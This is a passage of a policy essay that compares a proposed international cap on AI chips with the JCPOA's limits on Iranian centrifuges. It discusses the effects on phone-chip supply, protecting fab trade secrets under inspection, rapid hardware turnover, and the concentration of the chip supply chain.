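The permitted centrifuges at Natanz provided less than 5 percent of the enrichment that one large power reactor needs, and Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only such reactor. The cap on centrifuges therefore had almost no effect on Iran's electricity supply. But advanced fabs make chips for ordinary customers on the same lines as AI chips. Smartphone chips brought in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter.

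Suppose a fab uses 60 of every 100 wafers for AI processors and 40 for phone chips. If governments cut the total to 70, the fab would probably keep all 60 wafers for AI processors, which are more profitable, and leave only 10 for phone chips, reducing phone-chip production by 75 percent without reducing AI production.

The memory shortage may already be having a milder version of this effect. OKdiario's *Récord de 107,4 billones de wones de beneficio para Samsung* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter, while its phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion, compared with a profit of 3.6 trillion a year earlier. It adds that Samsung blamed component costs in July but mentioned only "cost pressures" in October. Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026) links the loss to higher memory prices. Weak sales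 of network equipment in North America also contributed.

A cap on finished AI chips could help phone makers. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM, so if memory makers produced less of it, they would have more capacity for the ordinary DRAM that phones use. The objection about civilian harm is therefore strong against a general cap on wafers or scanners, but much weaker against a cap on AI chips.

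AI chips have civilian uses too. SK hynix lists software development, customer service and search among the sources of demand. Under a cap, these services would compete for chips with the training of new models. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models, but serving a growing number of users would still require more chips.

An exemption for phone and car chips, like the JCPOA's exemption for reactor fuel, would help adapt the deal's model to commercial chip makers. The deal's limit on a plant's total capacity would work only at fabs designated for AI chips.

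### Trade secrets

Iran's centrifuges held few commercial secrets, because established enrichment companies already had much better machines. TSMC would have good reason to worry about foreign inspectors, because its market value of around $2 trillion depends heavily on manufacturing knowledge its competitors lack. Its new 2-nanometre process brought in roughly $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets about that process to help Tokyo Electron, one of TSMC's suppliers.

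Commercial enrichment plants offer a better precedent than Natanz. In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuge programmes, including the three behind Urenco, agreed with the IAEA on inspection rules that would protect their designs. Inspectors could enter the cascade halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. They looked for changes in the pipework that might allow higher enrichment, and did not need to study the centrifuges themselves.

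Inspectors at a fab could count wafers and identify masks without seeing process details such as the temperature, gas mixture and timing of each step. The JCPOA provided for inspectors from countries that had diplomatic relations with Iran, which excluded Americans. A country with advanced fabs might likewise refuse inspectors from countries with competing chipmakers. This would reduce the risk of leaks, although an intelligence service could still recruit an inspector from a third country.

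The less inspectors see, the more they have to trust counters and logs that the fab might tamper with. A fab could give inspectors daily access to those counters and logs and still protect its secrets, but it probably could not do so if they had unrestricted access to process records.

### The speed of change

The JCPOA took 20 months to negotiate after the interim deal of November 2013, and Iran's main centrifuge was still the IR-1 at the end. AI hardware would change more in that time. SK hynix expects shipments and revenue from HBM4, its newest high-bandwidth memory, to overtake those from the previous generation, HBM3E, in the fourth quarter of 2026. On that forecast, a treaty signed in January that limited only HBM3E would soon have covered less than half of the company's HBM shipments. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production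 shipments.

If regulators used a list of restricted chips, new chips would go unrestricted until they were added. The JCPOA handled this better by naming the centrifuge models Iran could use and requiring approval for new ones. A similar list of permitted chips would keep new products off the market until regulators approved them. A three-month delay could have postponed up to $20 billion of sales of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, although some customers would probably have bought older chips in the meantime.

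The Joint Commission's consensus rule would be too slow for these approvals. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new treaty. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over the total number of chips, but they might let a technical panel rate each new design by an agreed formula.

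### Where chips are easier to limit

Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Advanced fabs are also large, easy to spot, and dependent on foreign parts and service. These features make the JCPOA's monitoring of components and purchases more promising for chips than it was for centrifuges.

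Foreign trade would also make cheating expensive. Natanz had no foreign customers to lose, whereas a breach at TSMC could put $47 billion of quarterly sales at risk. A government that seized its fabs would also lose access to new machines and designs, and its chips would fall behind if other countries kept improving theirs. These losses might deter a government that valued its chip industry, but not one that expected a decisive military advantage from AI.

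Belfield acknowledges that his case depends on AI progress continuing to require large amounts of computing power. A cap would also be politically difficult, because the few governments that could enforce it are the ones whose industries would lose most from it. When SK hynix published its results in October, South Korea's main share index rose 6.6 percent in a day. A South Korean government that agreed to a cap would have to be prepared for a similar fall.
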